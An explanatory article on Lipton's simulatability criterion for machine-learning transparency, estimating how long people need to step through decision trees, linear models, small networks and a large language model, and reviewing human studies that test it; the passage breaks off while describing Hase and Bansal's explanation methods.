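# Transparency as the ability to step through a model's computation in reasonable time

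## Where the definition comes from and what it is part of

Simulatability is a criterion for calling a machine-learning model transparent. A model meets it when a person can take an input and the numbers the model learned in training and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, stated the criterion under this name. Courts and lenders were already using learned models by then. Many researchers thought that people ought to be able to understand such models, but few had written down what understanding them would involve.

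### Models, parameters and predictions

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function that turns an input *x* into a prediction, given parameters *θ*. The parameters are numbers that are set by training. Most models in practical use come from supervised learning. Developers supply a large collection of inputs paired with correct outputs, such as past loan applications paired with a record of who repaid, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the predictions fit the correct outputs. The trained model then gives predictions for new inputs. To check it, developers hold back some of the pairs during training and measure the share the model predicts correctly, called the test accuracy.

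A linear model is the simplest case. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to run models by hand. One worksheet shows a linear model with six parameters, which are five weights (0.2, −0.09, −0.26, 0 and −0.21) and a constant of 0.02 that is added at the end. If all five inputs equal 10, the products are 2, −0.9, −2.6, 0 and −2.1. Their sum is −3.6, and the constant brings the total to −3.58. The last step converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)), which here gives about 0.03. The output is "yes" if this number is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise, so here it is "no". A linear model with this last step is called logistic regression.

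At each branching point, a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a split value learned in training, and the result determines which branch comes next (TensorFlow, *Visualizing and interpreting decision trees*, 2023). The path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tree's parameters are the feature and split value at each branching point and the prediction at each leaf. Paths through the same tree can differ in length. In an example by Slack and colleagues, one input reaches its leaf after five comparisons and another after ten.

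A neural network chains many small linear models together. Each one, called a node, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and then applies a simple non-linear rule. In the networks that Slack and colleagues used, the rule is to replace any negative result with zero. Nodes sit in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden. One of their worksheets, filled in for the inputs −85 and −17, goes as follows. The first node multiplies −85 by −2.42 and −17 by 0, adds 0.84 and arrives at 206.54. Its two neighbours arrive at 16.42 and, after the rule for negatives, 0. Three more nodes take these three numbers as their inputs, and all three end up below zero and so pass on 0. The output node has nothing left but its own constant, −4.78, which the squeezing formula turns into roughly 0.01, a "no". (The text of the paper describes a single hidden layer of three nodes,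 though the worksheet has two.)

That network has 25 parameters, and computing its output takes only school arithmetic, except for the squeezing formula at the end, which a calculator can handle. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical scientific ones, such as Newton's laws, only in size. Size largely determines whether a model meets this criterion, because a person has to work through the calculations.

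### The complaint and the criterion

Lipton objected that authors often called their models interpretable without saying what the word meant, as though the claim needed no argument. He saw two possible reasons. Either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims that used it had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature pointed to the second. He most wanted to examine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks, meaning networks with many layers, are not. He answered that it depends on what "interpretable" means, and that anyone who makes such a claim should choose a definition first.

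Simulatability is one of the definitions of transparency that Lipton offered. In the strictest sense, he wrote, a model might count as transparent if a person can contemplate the whole model at once, which suggests that an interpretable model is a simple one. More concretely, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He left what counts as "reasonable" to judgement. His wording is tentative ("we might think, for example"), more so than the definition's later use as a standard would suggest. It is also not obvious that contemplating a model at once is the same as stepping through it, and Lipton did not comment on the shift from one to the other.

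Three years later, Slack and colleagues still found that papers meant different things by "interpretability". They also complained that researchers who claimed interpretability seldom measured whether people could do anything with the model.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorted the existing proposals under two questions. Transparency, which is a person's understanding of the mechanism itself, falls under "How does the model work?" Post-hoc explanations fall under "What else can the model tell me?" They account for a prediction after it has been made and need not describe the calculation that produced it.

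Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output, though Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can yield a very different map. Another method fits a small linear model that approximates the large one near a single input. Developers can also explain a diagnosis by example, showing other tumours that the model treats as similar, or train a second model to write explanations in words. In one system Lipton describes, the second model was trained on explanations from human players, so its sentences could sound plausible and still misdescribe what the first model did.

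Explaining a model's decisions after the fact works on models of any size and doesn't reduce their accuracy. It is also the only way in which people are interpretable, since nobody can step through the workings of a colleague's brain, and the process by which people decide may be separate from the process by which they explain. Lipton cites reporting on university admissions in which officials credited their decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, and these stated reasons often hid racial or gender discrimination. He warns that a developer who tunes explanations until users like them could, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are similarly misleading.

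Transparency, for its part, can apply at three levels.

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. Lipton's example is the sparse linear model, in which most of the weights are exactly zero after training with a method such as the lasso. A person can skip the inputs with zero weights, so they have far fewer products to work out than in a dense model with the same inputs.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. For example, a branching point in a decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable, however small they are. The inputs in the worksheets of Slack and colleagues are letters attached to made-up data, so a person can finish the calculation even though no part of it means anything. Lipton was wary of decomposability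 even where a model seems to have it. A weight in a linear model may seem to show how strongly an input is linked to the outcome, but the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. When Lipton wrote, the training methods for deep networks worked very well in practice, but nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

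Whether linear models are more transparent than deep networks depends on the level of transparency. Linear models do better on algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs. To match a deep network's accuracy, they also often need inputs that experts have engineered by hand, which makes them lose decomposability. A deep network can start from raw or lightly processed data whose meaning is clear.

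### Why anyone asks for interpretability

Lipton also traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what models are trained and tested for and what matters once they are in use. The usual measures of a supervised model need only its predictions and the correct answers, so developers can compute them for any model, however opaque. He inferred that people who still ask for interpretability must care about something those measures leave out.

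He applied this first to trust. If trusting a model means only expecting it to be accurate, good test results should be enough and interpretability would have no purpose. But suppose a police force uses a model's crime forecasts to decide where to send its officers. Someone could trust the forecasts and still doubt that the model accounts for racial bias in the arrest data, or for its own role in sending more officers to over-policed neighbourhoods.

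Some aims are hard to write as a formula. An employer who automates hiring wants productive staff but also an ethical and legal process, and nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. If somebody did, developers could train the model on it directly and, by Lipton's argument, much of the demand for interpretable models would go away. Courts face the same problem when they use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release. Accurate predictions can still discriminate by race, so people who want fairness tend to ask for interpretable models.

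The other source of mismatch is a change in circumstances. Held-out test data normally come from the same source as the training data, so a good test score is little evidence that a model will still do well after circumstances change. In a later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier could learn to call every orange object a basketball and still do well on the held-out photographs, since those contain no other orange objects either. Patterns that predict well in the training data but fail when the circumstances or the use of the model change are called spurious correlations.

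Sometimes using the model changes the circumstances. People who want credit can improve their debt ratio, and so their score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more than before. If enough of them do this, the score may no longer be a good predictor. FICO, the American credit-scoring company in Lipton's example, trains its models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. So borrowers could game the score even though it came from a type of model that people call interpretable.

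Lipton's diagnosis explains how the criterion of stepping through a model's computation became linked to hopes of detecting unfair decisions and spurious correlations. It does not show that a person who steps through a model will find either problem, and Lipton, whose paper contains no experiments, did not claim that it did. He listed causal knowledge and useful information for human decision-makers among the other things people want from interpretability, and observed that most of the available techniques did not fit the problems they were meant for.

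### What later papers made of the levels

Later work adopted these levels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, organised its account of transparent models around them. Linear models and decision trees can qualify at all three levels if they are small enough and their inputs make sense to the user, while multi-layer neural networks qualify at none and need post-hoc explanation. The survey also treats the levels as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. This is hard to reconcile with worksheets that use meaningless letters, since a person can work through the calculation without knowing what the letters represent.

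Papers from 2026 still use the scheme, with some changes. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 methods on 216 datasets and gave each method a primary level. They classed decision trees, limited to a depth of six, as simulatable. They classed linear models as decomposable, including the lasso, which was Lipton's own example of simulatability. Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" to refer to the training procedure, but Billa and colleagues use it to mean the openness of the path from input to output. The 2019 survey had already moved in that direction.

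Huynh, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees*, stay closer to the original definition. They adopt simulatability and decomposability as design requirements, leave out training, and specify that a biologist should be able to carry out the computations for a single example in reasonable time. Ordinary decision trees make this hard for DNA because each comparison looks at one position in the sequence, so a tree needs many comparisons to detect a pattern spread over several positions. Their method therefore uses a language model to propose richer features, such as the proportion of Gs in a stretch of the sequence, and builds the tree from those. The resulting tree is shorter, but each comparison takes longer because the biologist has to work out the feature's value, for example by counting the Gs.

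The word "simulatability" has since gained a second meaning. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses it for the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs after receiving explanations of them. A better name for this is "prediction from explanations", because a person can do it well without seeing the model's parameters. It also tests the explanations, whereas Lipton's criterion applies to the model.

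Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that several foundational works, including Lipton's paper, provide neither a formal way to verify that a model is interpretable nor principles for designing one that is. This criticism is partly fair for simulatability. The criterion suggests a test, which is to have a person work through the model's computation by hand, but it doesn't specify who that person is or how long they get.

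## What must be stepped through, by whom, and in what time

Applying Lipton's criterion to a model requires first specifying which calculations count, who carries them out, what aids that person may use, and how much time they have. After that, checking whether the model meets the criterion takes only arithmetic.

### The four variables

Lipton wanted the person to go through every calculation the prediction requires. The required calculations depend on what the prediction is. In the worksheets of Slack and colleagues, a person who only wants the "yes" or "no" can skip the squeezing formula and look at the sign of the total, because the formula gives at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least 0. Someone who wants the probability has to use the formula. Preparing the inputs also counts if the person has to do it, as when the biologist counts Gs for the DNA trees of Huynh and colleagues.

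The number of steps also depends on what counts as a single step. Slack and colleagues rewrote the prediction code of scikit-learn, a software library, in plain Python and counted the arithmetic and logical operations as it ran. They meant this count to represent the work a user must do "in their head or via a calculator". At each branching point of a decision tree, their program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes the comparison. With two more operations at the end, a path of ten comparisons takes 32 operations and a path of five takes 17. Most people would probably count the first path as ten steps, so two reasonable ways of counting can differ by a factor of about three.

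Lipton specified only that the person is human, but later surveys take the audience into account. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, count a decision tree as simulatable when people can understand it without a mathematical background. They count a Bayesian model as simulatable when its target audience can understand the statistical relationships between variables from which it is built. Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022), in *Model Transparency and Interpretability*, a survey for the insurance industry, observe that "interpretation" can refer to different degrees of understanding depending on the target population.

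Authors also differ in the aids they assume a person has. Belle and Papantonis write of calculating a model's decision "simply by thought", and note that a very large number of simple rules would make this impossible. Delcaillau and colleagues describe a person who simulates the whole decision process internally, but in their next sentence the person performs all the necessary calculations, which sounds more like work on paper. Slack and colleagues define the task as running a model without a computer, though in their worksheets they tell people to use Google's search bar for the squeezing formula.

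Aids help more with some models than with others, because models differ in how much a person has to remember. In a tree, the person only has to remember their place. In a linear model, they have to remember one running total. In the 25-parameter network from the worksheet, they have to remember all three results from the first layer while they compute the next, and few people could do this in their heads with decimals. With aids, they can write the results on paper and multiply with a calculator. The permitted aids can't include a computer that runs the model, because then every model would count as transparent.

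A model's layout also helps people step through it. Slack and colleagues drew their trees as flow charts and turned the other models into fill-in-the-blank forms, with one page for each layer of the network, so participants needed no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Most participants probably wouldn't have known where to start if they had been given just a list of the network's 25 parameters, even though it contains the same numbers.

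### The criterion as an inequality

Let *N* be the number of steps the model takes on an input, *s* the number of seconds that a particular person with particular aids needs for each step, and *T* the number of seconds they have. The person can step through the prediction if

*N* × *s* ≤ *T*.

In a linear model or an ordinary neural network, the number of steps *N* is the same for every input. In a tree, it depends on the path. In a list of rules that a person checks in order, it depends on which rule applies first. If the list has 1,000 rules with three conditions each, an input that fits the first rule takes three comparisons, and an input that fits only the last can take 3,000. To claim that a person can step through a model in reasonable time for every input, we have to use the largest *N*.

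The inequality assumes that the person makes no mistakes. Slack and colleagues require the correct output, and they expect every user to make a mistake eventually if the model is large enough. If a person gets each step wrong independently with a 1% chance, the chance of a faultless run of *N* steps is 0.99^*N*. This is about 80% for 22 steps and 37% for 100 steps. Even a person who averages one mistake per 10,000 steps has only about a 14% chance of completing 20,000 steps without one. Some mistakes don't change the output, so the chance of getting the right answer is higher than these figures. Still, a long calculation can fail the criterion in practice even when the person has time to finish it.

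### The whole model or one prediction

Lipton noticed that a decision tree can be very large and still produce each prediction quickly, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path from the root to a leaf. He therefore suggested that simulatability might have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

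In a full decision tree, where every path has the same length, reading every branching point can take far longer than stepping through one prediction. Each extra level adds one comparison to a path but roughly doubles the number of branching points. A tree of depth 10 needs 10 comparisons for a prediction and has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 branching points. If each comparison or branching point takes five seconds, the prediction takes 50 seconds and reading all the branching points takes about 85 minutes. At depth 20, the prediction takes 100 seconds, but reading the more than one million branching points would take about two months without a break.

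Linear models can show a similar gap. A spam filter might have 10,000 inputs, each 1 if a certain word occurs in the email and 0 if it doesn't. An email with 200 different words needs only 200 of the weights. A person who has found them in the table can add them up, along with the constant, in about 17 minutes. Reading all 10,000 weights would take about 14 hours.

To test a model's size, we replace *N* in the inequality with the number of parts the person has to read, such as branching points or weights. This gives a minimum, because Lipton's strictest wording requires the person to hold the whole model in mind, which is harder than reading each part once. Slack and colleagues similarly distinguish global interpretability, which covers all the decision paths in a model, from local interpretability, which covers the result for one input and small changes to it. Their operation count measures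 local work. For global understanding, they point to measures that programmers use, such as cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program.

A person can confirm how the depth-10 tree reached one decision by following a single path, which passes through only 10 of the tree's 1,023 branching points.

### The same test on models of very different sizes

The times below assume five seconds a step for every model. That seems fair for comparing models but too short for multiplying decimals, since some participants in the study by Slack and colleagues spent more than 30 minutes on a single network.

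A small neural network with two inputs, three hidden nodes and one output takes 22 steps to compute, or just under two minutes. Each hidden node needs two multiplications, one addition to combine the products, another to add the constant, and a comparison with zero, for a total of 15 steps across the three nodes. The output node needs three multiplications, two additions to combine the products and one to add the constant. The last step is checking the sign of the result.

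A linear model with 10,000 inputs that can take any value needs 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions, including one for the constant. At about five seconds each, these 20,000 steps take about 28 hours.

Large language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its model Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion are active. Only some are active because the model is a mixture of experts. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it contains 128 specialised sub-networks, the "experts", and each step of computation uses only four of them and one shared expert. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a person would need about 16,500 years to step through the 104 billion operations for a single token.

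| Model | Steps for one prediction | Time | Parts of the whole model | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decision tree, depth 10 | 10 | 50 seconds | 1,023 branching points | 85 minutes |
| Network with 2 inputs, 3 hidden nodes, 1 output | 22 | 110 seconds | 13 parameters | 65 seconds |
| Linear model, 10,000 inputs | 20,000 | 28 hours | 10,001 parameters | 14 hours |
| Mistral Large 4, one token | 104 billion | 16,500 years | 1.05 trillion parameters | 166,000 years |

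None of the times include breaks. The count for the tree's size leaves out its 1,024 leaves, which would double the reading time.

The estimate for the language model is probably too low. It leaves out the calculations that choose the experts and those that relate each token to earlier ones, and the latter grow with the length of the text. It also assumes that the preceding tokens have already been processed. A person starting from a 20-token question would need about 330,000 years to work through it and reach the first token of the answer. These corrections could not change the conclusion, since a person would need to perform more than 700,000 steps a second to compute a single token in a 40-hour week.

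Whether the tree or the small network is more transparent depends on the subtype. The tree needs fewer steps to make a prediction, but the network has far fewer parts to read.

### Why no type of model passes automatically

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. They can be less transparent than a compact neural network if they have enough inputs, rules or levels. For example, the linear model needs about 900 times as many steps as the small network and has about 770 times as many parameters.

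Delcaillau and colleagues report the more common view, that decision trees are simulatable because they are visually simple, and they count decision rules as simulatable too. This view can't be right in general about the size of the whole model, since nobody could take in a diagram with a million branching points. It is more defensible for the work of a single prediction than Lipton's conclusion suggests. A full tree with more than a trillion leaves has a depth of only 40, so a prediction takes 200 seconds at five seconds a comparison (though finding the right page of such a tree would take longer). Predictions are slow only if the tree is lopsided, with some very long paths. In the extreme case, each comparison splits off a single leaf, and a tree with 1,000 leaves has a path of 999 comparisons. Trees are therefore not guaranteed to pass on either subtype, but they fail on the second only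 if they have this unusual shape.

Belle and Papantonis consider most types of model simulatable only under certain conditions. Linear and rule-based models can qualify if people can read their variables and if they don't have too many interactions or rules. The same goes for *k*-nearest neighbours, which stores the training examples and bases its prediction on the ones most similar to the input. With 10 stored examples of two inputs each, a person needs about 60 steps to find the most similar one, which takes five minutes. With 1,000 stored examples of five inputs each, they need about 15,000 steps and 21 hours.

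The table in their survey marks simulatability as "not applicable" for multi-layer neural networks and for tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trees. But a person can step through small models of both kinds. The network with three hidden nodes takes less than two minutes. An ensemble of three trees, each of depth 3, needs nine comparisons and a majority vote, which is as many steps as the single tree of depth 10. The ensemble also has only 21 branching points, compared with 1,023 in the single tree.

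Belle and Papantonis qualify the table in the text of their survey, where they write that the line between transparent and opaque models isn't binary and that a neural network with no hidden layers could be simulatable. If such a network ends with the squeezing formula, it is the same as logistic regression, so one calculation can belong both to a type considered transparent and to a type considered opaque. They also say that people call deep learning opaque by convention, partly because applications rarely use very small networks. The convention is reasonable for the sizes that developers usually choose, but it is less useful to someone who has a particular model and can count its steps.

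### How vague is "reasonable"?

Lipton thought the limits of human cognition would keep the ambiguity of "reasonable" to several orders of magnitude. The inequality can be used to check this, because it sets the largest number of steps a person can manage at *T* divided by *s*.

At one extreme, a person who has a minute and needs 30 seconds per step can work through two steps. At the other, a person who spends a working year of 2,000 hours on one prediction and needs only a second per step can work through 7.2 million, or 3.6 million times as many. Few people would call a year reasonable. If each step takes five seconds and the time allowed ranges from ten minutes to a 40-hour week, the limit ranges from 120 to 28,800 steps, a factor of 240.

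So Lipton's claim holds up, and it is enough to show that large language models are not transparent in this sense. One token from Mistral Large 4 takes about 14,000 times as many steps as the person with a whole year could manage, which is too many on any plausible reading of "reasonable".

But the other models in the table take 10, 22 and 20,000 steps to make a prediction, and all three counts fall within the wider range of several orders of magnitude. Two people could therefore agree on the definition and the operation count and still disagree about whether the linear model is transparent. The claim Lipton examines about linear models and deep networks often concerns models in this range, whose transparency depends on who is stepping through them and how much time that person has.

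### An engineer, a judge and an applicant

Suppose an engineer can spend a 40-hour week on a model, a judge can spend an hour on a risk score in one case, and a loan applicant can spend ten minutes on a refusal. If each step takes five seconds, the engineer can work through 28,800 steps, the judge 720 and the applicant 120.

All three people have time to step through a single prediction by the depth-10 tree or the small network. Only the engineer has time to do this for the linear model with 10,000 inputs, which would take most of the week, and nobody has time to do it for the language model. If the person has to read the whole tree, the engineer could finish easily, but the judge would run out of time after 720 of the 1,023 branching points.

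Whether a model is transparent also depends on how fast the person works. Suppose the applicant isn't used to decimals and needs 30 seconds for each step. They can still follow the tree in five minutes, but the network now takes 11 minutes, which is too long. The engineer wouldn't notice this difference between the two models. Someone who tests a model only on colleagues could therefore call it transparent when many of the people it affects can't follow it in time.

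The three people may also need different subtypes. According to Belle and Papantonis, data scientists want to debug and improve a model, risk analysts want to check that it is robust, regulators want to inspect its reliability and its effects on customers, and consumers want to know how decisions are made and could affect them. The work of data scientists and risk analysts, and much of the regulators' work, involves many possible inputs, so the size of the whole model matters, but a consumer may only need the steps behind one decision.

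Even a consumer often wants a little more than that. In the magazine version of his paper, Lipton observes that someone refused a loan may want to know the reasoning so they can strengthen their next application or contest a wrong premise. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model. The attorney may want to check that the score was calculated correctly, and then argue about how much small changes in the client's features would alter it. The attorney can check the score with one run through the model but needs a new calculation for each change.

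The work each change adds depends on the model. In a linear model, a person who has kept the old total can multiply the change in an input by that input's weight and add the result, which takes two steps however many inputs there are. Even for the model with 10,000 inputs, which takes 28 hours to run the first time, the person can find the new total in ten seconds. In the small network, a change in one input affects all three hidden nodes, so the person has to redo most of the calculation. In the tree, a change may lead to a different branch, but following the new path takes at most ten comparisons.

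The inequality also assumes that the person has the parameters. A loan applicant can't step through even a tree of depth 3 if the lender keeps it secret. Anyone can download the parameters of Mistral Large 4, which the company released on 29 October 2026 according to news.at, but nobody could work through them in a lifetime. A person can therefore simulate a model only if it is small enough and they can see its parameters.

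## How the criterion is tested on people

Counting steps gives an estimate of how long a person would need to work through a model, but it doesn't show how often they would get the right answer. To measure that, researchers have to give people a model and check their answers. Slack and colleagues did this, closely following Lipton's wording. Several later studies that use the word "simulatability" instead measure how well people predict a model's output from explanations.

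### Running a model by hand

Slack and colleagues recruited their 1,000 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. Everyone had at least a high-school education and received $3.50. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The team had trained these models on four made-up datasets with two, three or five inputs, simple enough for every model to reach 100% test accuracy. They dropped a planned dataset with ten inputs after seeing how long people took in the pilot studies.

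Participants did two tasks with each model. First they ran it on an input, using the flow charts and fill-in forms. Then they saw the same input with one value slightly changed and had to give the new output. For the logistic regression and the network, the page showed their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them, so participants had to reason from the first run.

The network worksheet with the inputs −85 and −17 illustrates what this takes. In the second task, −85 becomes −89. On the first run, the three nodes in the second layer had totals of −0.83, −221.19 and −85.06, and the rule for negatives turned all three into 0. The first total can't change, because all of that node's weights are 0. The other two are too far below zero for a change of 4 in one input to make them positive, so the output must still be "no". A participant could fill in every blank correctly on the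 first run without noticing any of this.

The team chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time on either task. Repeating the first answer on the second task would also be right half the time. They analysed the answers of 930 people who had solved a simple addition problem and confirmed at the end that they had really tried.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
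|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| After a small change of input | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both tasks | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with the tree than with either of the other models. The difference between logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant when people ran the models, perhaps because the worksheets looked similar, but it was significant in the second task, when the input changed. Of the participants who had run the tree correctly, 83% also got the second task right, compared with 72% for logistic regression and 61% for the network.

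Slack and colleagues concluded that trees and logistic regression are "locally interpretable", meaning that people can do both tasks, and that neural networks are not. But they set a low threshold. A model passed a task if the share of participants who got it right was significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. With 930 participants, about 513 correct answers (55%) would have been enough, after the team's correction for running many statistical tests. All three models passed the first task. The neural network failed only the second, where 499 participants answered correctly, which would have been enough without the correction.

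A model can pass this test even when most people can't work through it, because participants only have to do better than a coin toss. If some participants ran the model correctly and everyone else had a 50% chance of being right by luck, the results would mean that about 54% ran the tree correctly, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. This is a simplification, since some mistakes leave the final answer unchanged and others make a wrong answer more likely than a right one.

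Suppose a defence attorney checks a client's risk score, the court's software gets one yes-or-no score in 100 wrong, and the attorney is as accurate as the participants were with the network. If the attorney's answer differs from the software's, there is about a 1.5% chance that the software is wrong, because the attorney makes mistakes far more often. If the attorney is as accurate as the participants were with the tree, the chance is about 3%. An attorney who repeats the calculation, or asks a colleague to do it independently, would learn more from a disagreement.

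The team also tested whether their operation count predicts how hard a model is for people to simulate. They preregistered the hypotheses that more operations would mean more time and lower accuracy. Time did increase with the count. Neural networks took so long that the team concluded people can't simulate them when time is short. They suspected that participants kept going only for fear of losing their pay.

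Accuracy clearly fell as the operation count rose only for decision trees, although the paper's abstract states the result without this restriction. Trees are well suited to this comparison because their operation count depends on the input. The count for the other two models doesn't, so the study covered a narrower range of counts for them. Some participants may also have completely misunderstood the worksheets for those two models, which would hide any effect of the operation count.

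Participants consistently failed on the largest networks. Slack and colleagues took this as a sign that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, but called for further work. None of their trees or logistic regressions needed a similar number of operations, so the networks themselves could be the difficulty, rather than the number of operations. If there is a limit near 100, it is far below the 720 operations that a judge could do in an hour at five seconds each, so people might start to get wrong answers long before they run out of time.

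The study scored only the final "yes" or "no", whereas Lipton's criterion covers every calculation leading to it. The forms also had blanks for the intermediate results. A researcher could use those answers to measure how often people get a single step wrong, and from that estimate how long a model can be before most people fail.

### Rule sets and formulas

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested people on rule sets, in which each line gives a condition and the output that follows if it holds. To keep prior knowledge from helping, the team wrote rules by hand about the food that imaginary aliens like, and ran parallel experiments about the aliens' medicines. Participants read a few observations, such as the weather and the alien's mood, and used the rules to recommend a food. This amounts to stepping through the model's computation,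 because the rule set is the whole model. In other questions, participants checked a supplied recommendation or decided whether changing one observation would change its correctness.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but analysed the answers of only 367. Nearly all the others had failed the practice questions. The researchers believe many of them were rushing to get paid, which is plausible, but some may have been unable to follow the rules. The results therefore come only from people who could already do the task.

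People took more time with longer and more complex rule sets. Each extra line added about one second, and each extra item in a rule's output added about two seconds, but these effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. A newly defined concept used by several rules added about six seconds in both settings. People were 8 to 13 seconds slower when such a concept had its own name and line than when the rules spelled it out each time, though the team had expected them to be faster.

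An operation count that treats every step alike would miss the fact that people can skim past a line that doesn't apply, but have to work out a concept and remember the result. Assuming five seconds for every step is therefore good enough for comparing models whose sizes differ by a factor of a thousand, but probably not for choosing between two short rule sets.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer on harder rule sets. The rule sets were also short, with at most ten lines apart from definitions, and the practice questions had already screened out the people most likely to make mistakes. So the result doesn't contradict the fall in accuracy that Slack and colleagues found for trees. Questions about a changed observation took people 9 to 21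 seconds longer than recommending a food, and people got them wrong more often.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, generated 1,000 random mathematical formulas and put multiple-choice questions about them in an online survey. They received 334 responses of eight questions each. Half the questions were about simulatability. One was to choose which of −410, −41, 410 and −20.5 is closest to the output of (5*x*₁ + 1) / cos(*x*₂ − 3.14) when *x*₁ is 8 and *x*₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41.

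Respondents can rule out some options by their sign or rough size, so this test is looser than one that requires working through every calculation. (Experiments on apartment prices instead measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output.) The other half of the questions were about how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it is always defined. Virgolin and colleagues used these to measure decomposability, although Lipton defines decomposability as the parts of a model having an intuitive meaning.

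They then fitted a linear model that estimates how interpretable a formula is, as a percentage:

79.1 − 0.2*l* − 0.5*o* − 3.4*n* − 4.5*c*

Here *l* is the total number of variables, constants and operations, and *o* is the number of operations. *n* is the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and cosines, and *c* is the number of times one of these directly follows another. Adding "+ 3" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9 points, because it adds one constant and one operation. Taking the cosine of a formula lowers the score by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the formula is already a sine. By this estimate, adding one operation can increase a formula's difficulty nearly ten times as much as adding another.

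The weights are rough. The team fitted them to 73 data points, and the model's estimates are off by 26% on average. The score also multiplies the share of correct answers by people's confidence in them and pools the two kinds of question. It can help a training algorithm choose between formulas, which is what the team used it for, but we can't use it to work out how many people could run a given formula.

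### From running a model to predicting it

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, 2017) proposed tasks for measuring interpretability that changed how researchers used the word. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two of them. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they receive an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predict the model's output for a changed version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that people edit the input themselves until the output changes. Hase and Bansal asked for predictions instead because they are easier to collect in large numbers.

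Lage and colleagues took their tasks from the same proposal. In their experiments, the rule set is both the explanation and the model, so a person who predicts from the explanation is also stepping through the model. For a neural network, the explanation might be a list of important words or a similar example from the training data. A person who uses either to predict the output doesn't work through any of the network's calculations.

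The definitions changed along with the tasks. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs", with no mention of parameters, calculations or reasonable time. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses the word for prediction from explanations.

People can often predict a model's outputs without any explanation. If an image classifier identifies animals correctly 95% of the time, anyone who can name the animals can predict most of its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore measured how well people predicted a model's outputs on the same inputs before and after seeing explanations. They also chose inputs on which the model was right half the time, so that knowing the correct answer would not help people predict the output.

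The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations added and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an altered input, first without an explanation of its original prediction and then with one.

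Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model around a single input. Anchor looks for a rule that almost guarantees the prediction. A third method shows changes to the input that would flip the output, and a fourth shows a similar case from the training data, called a prototype. The fifth combines the other four.

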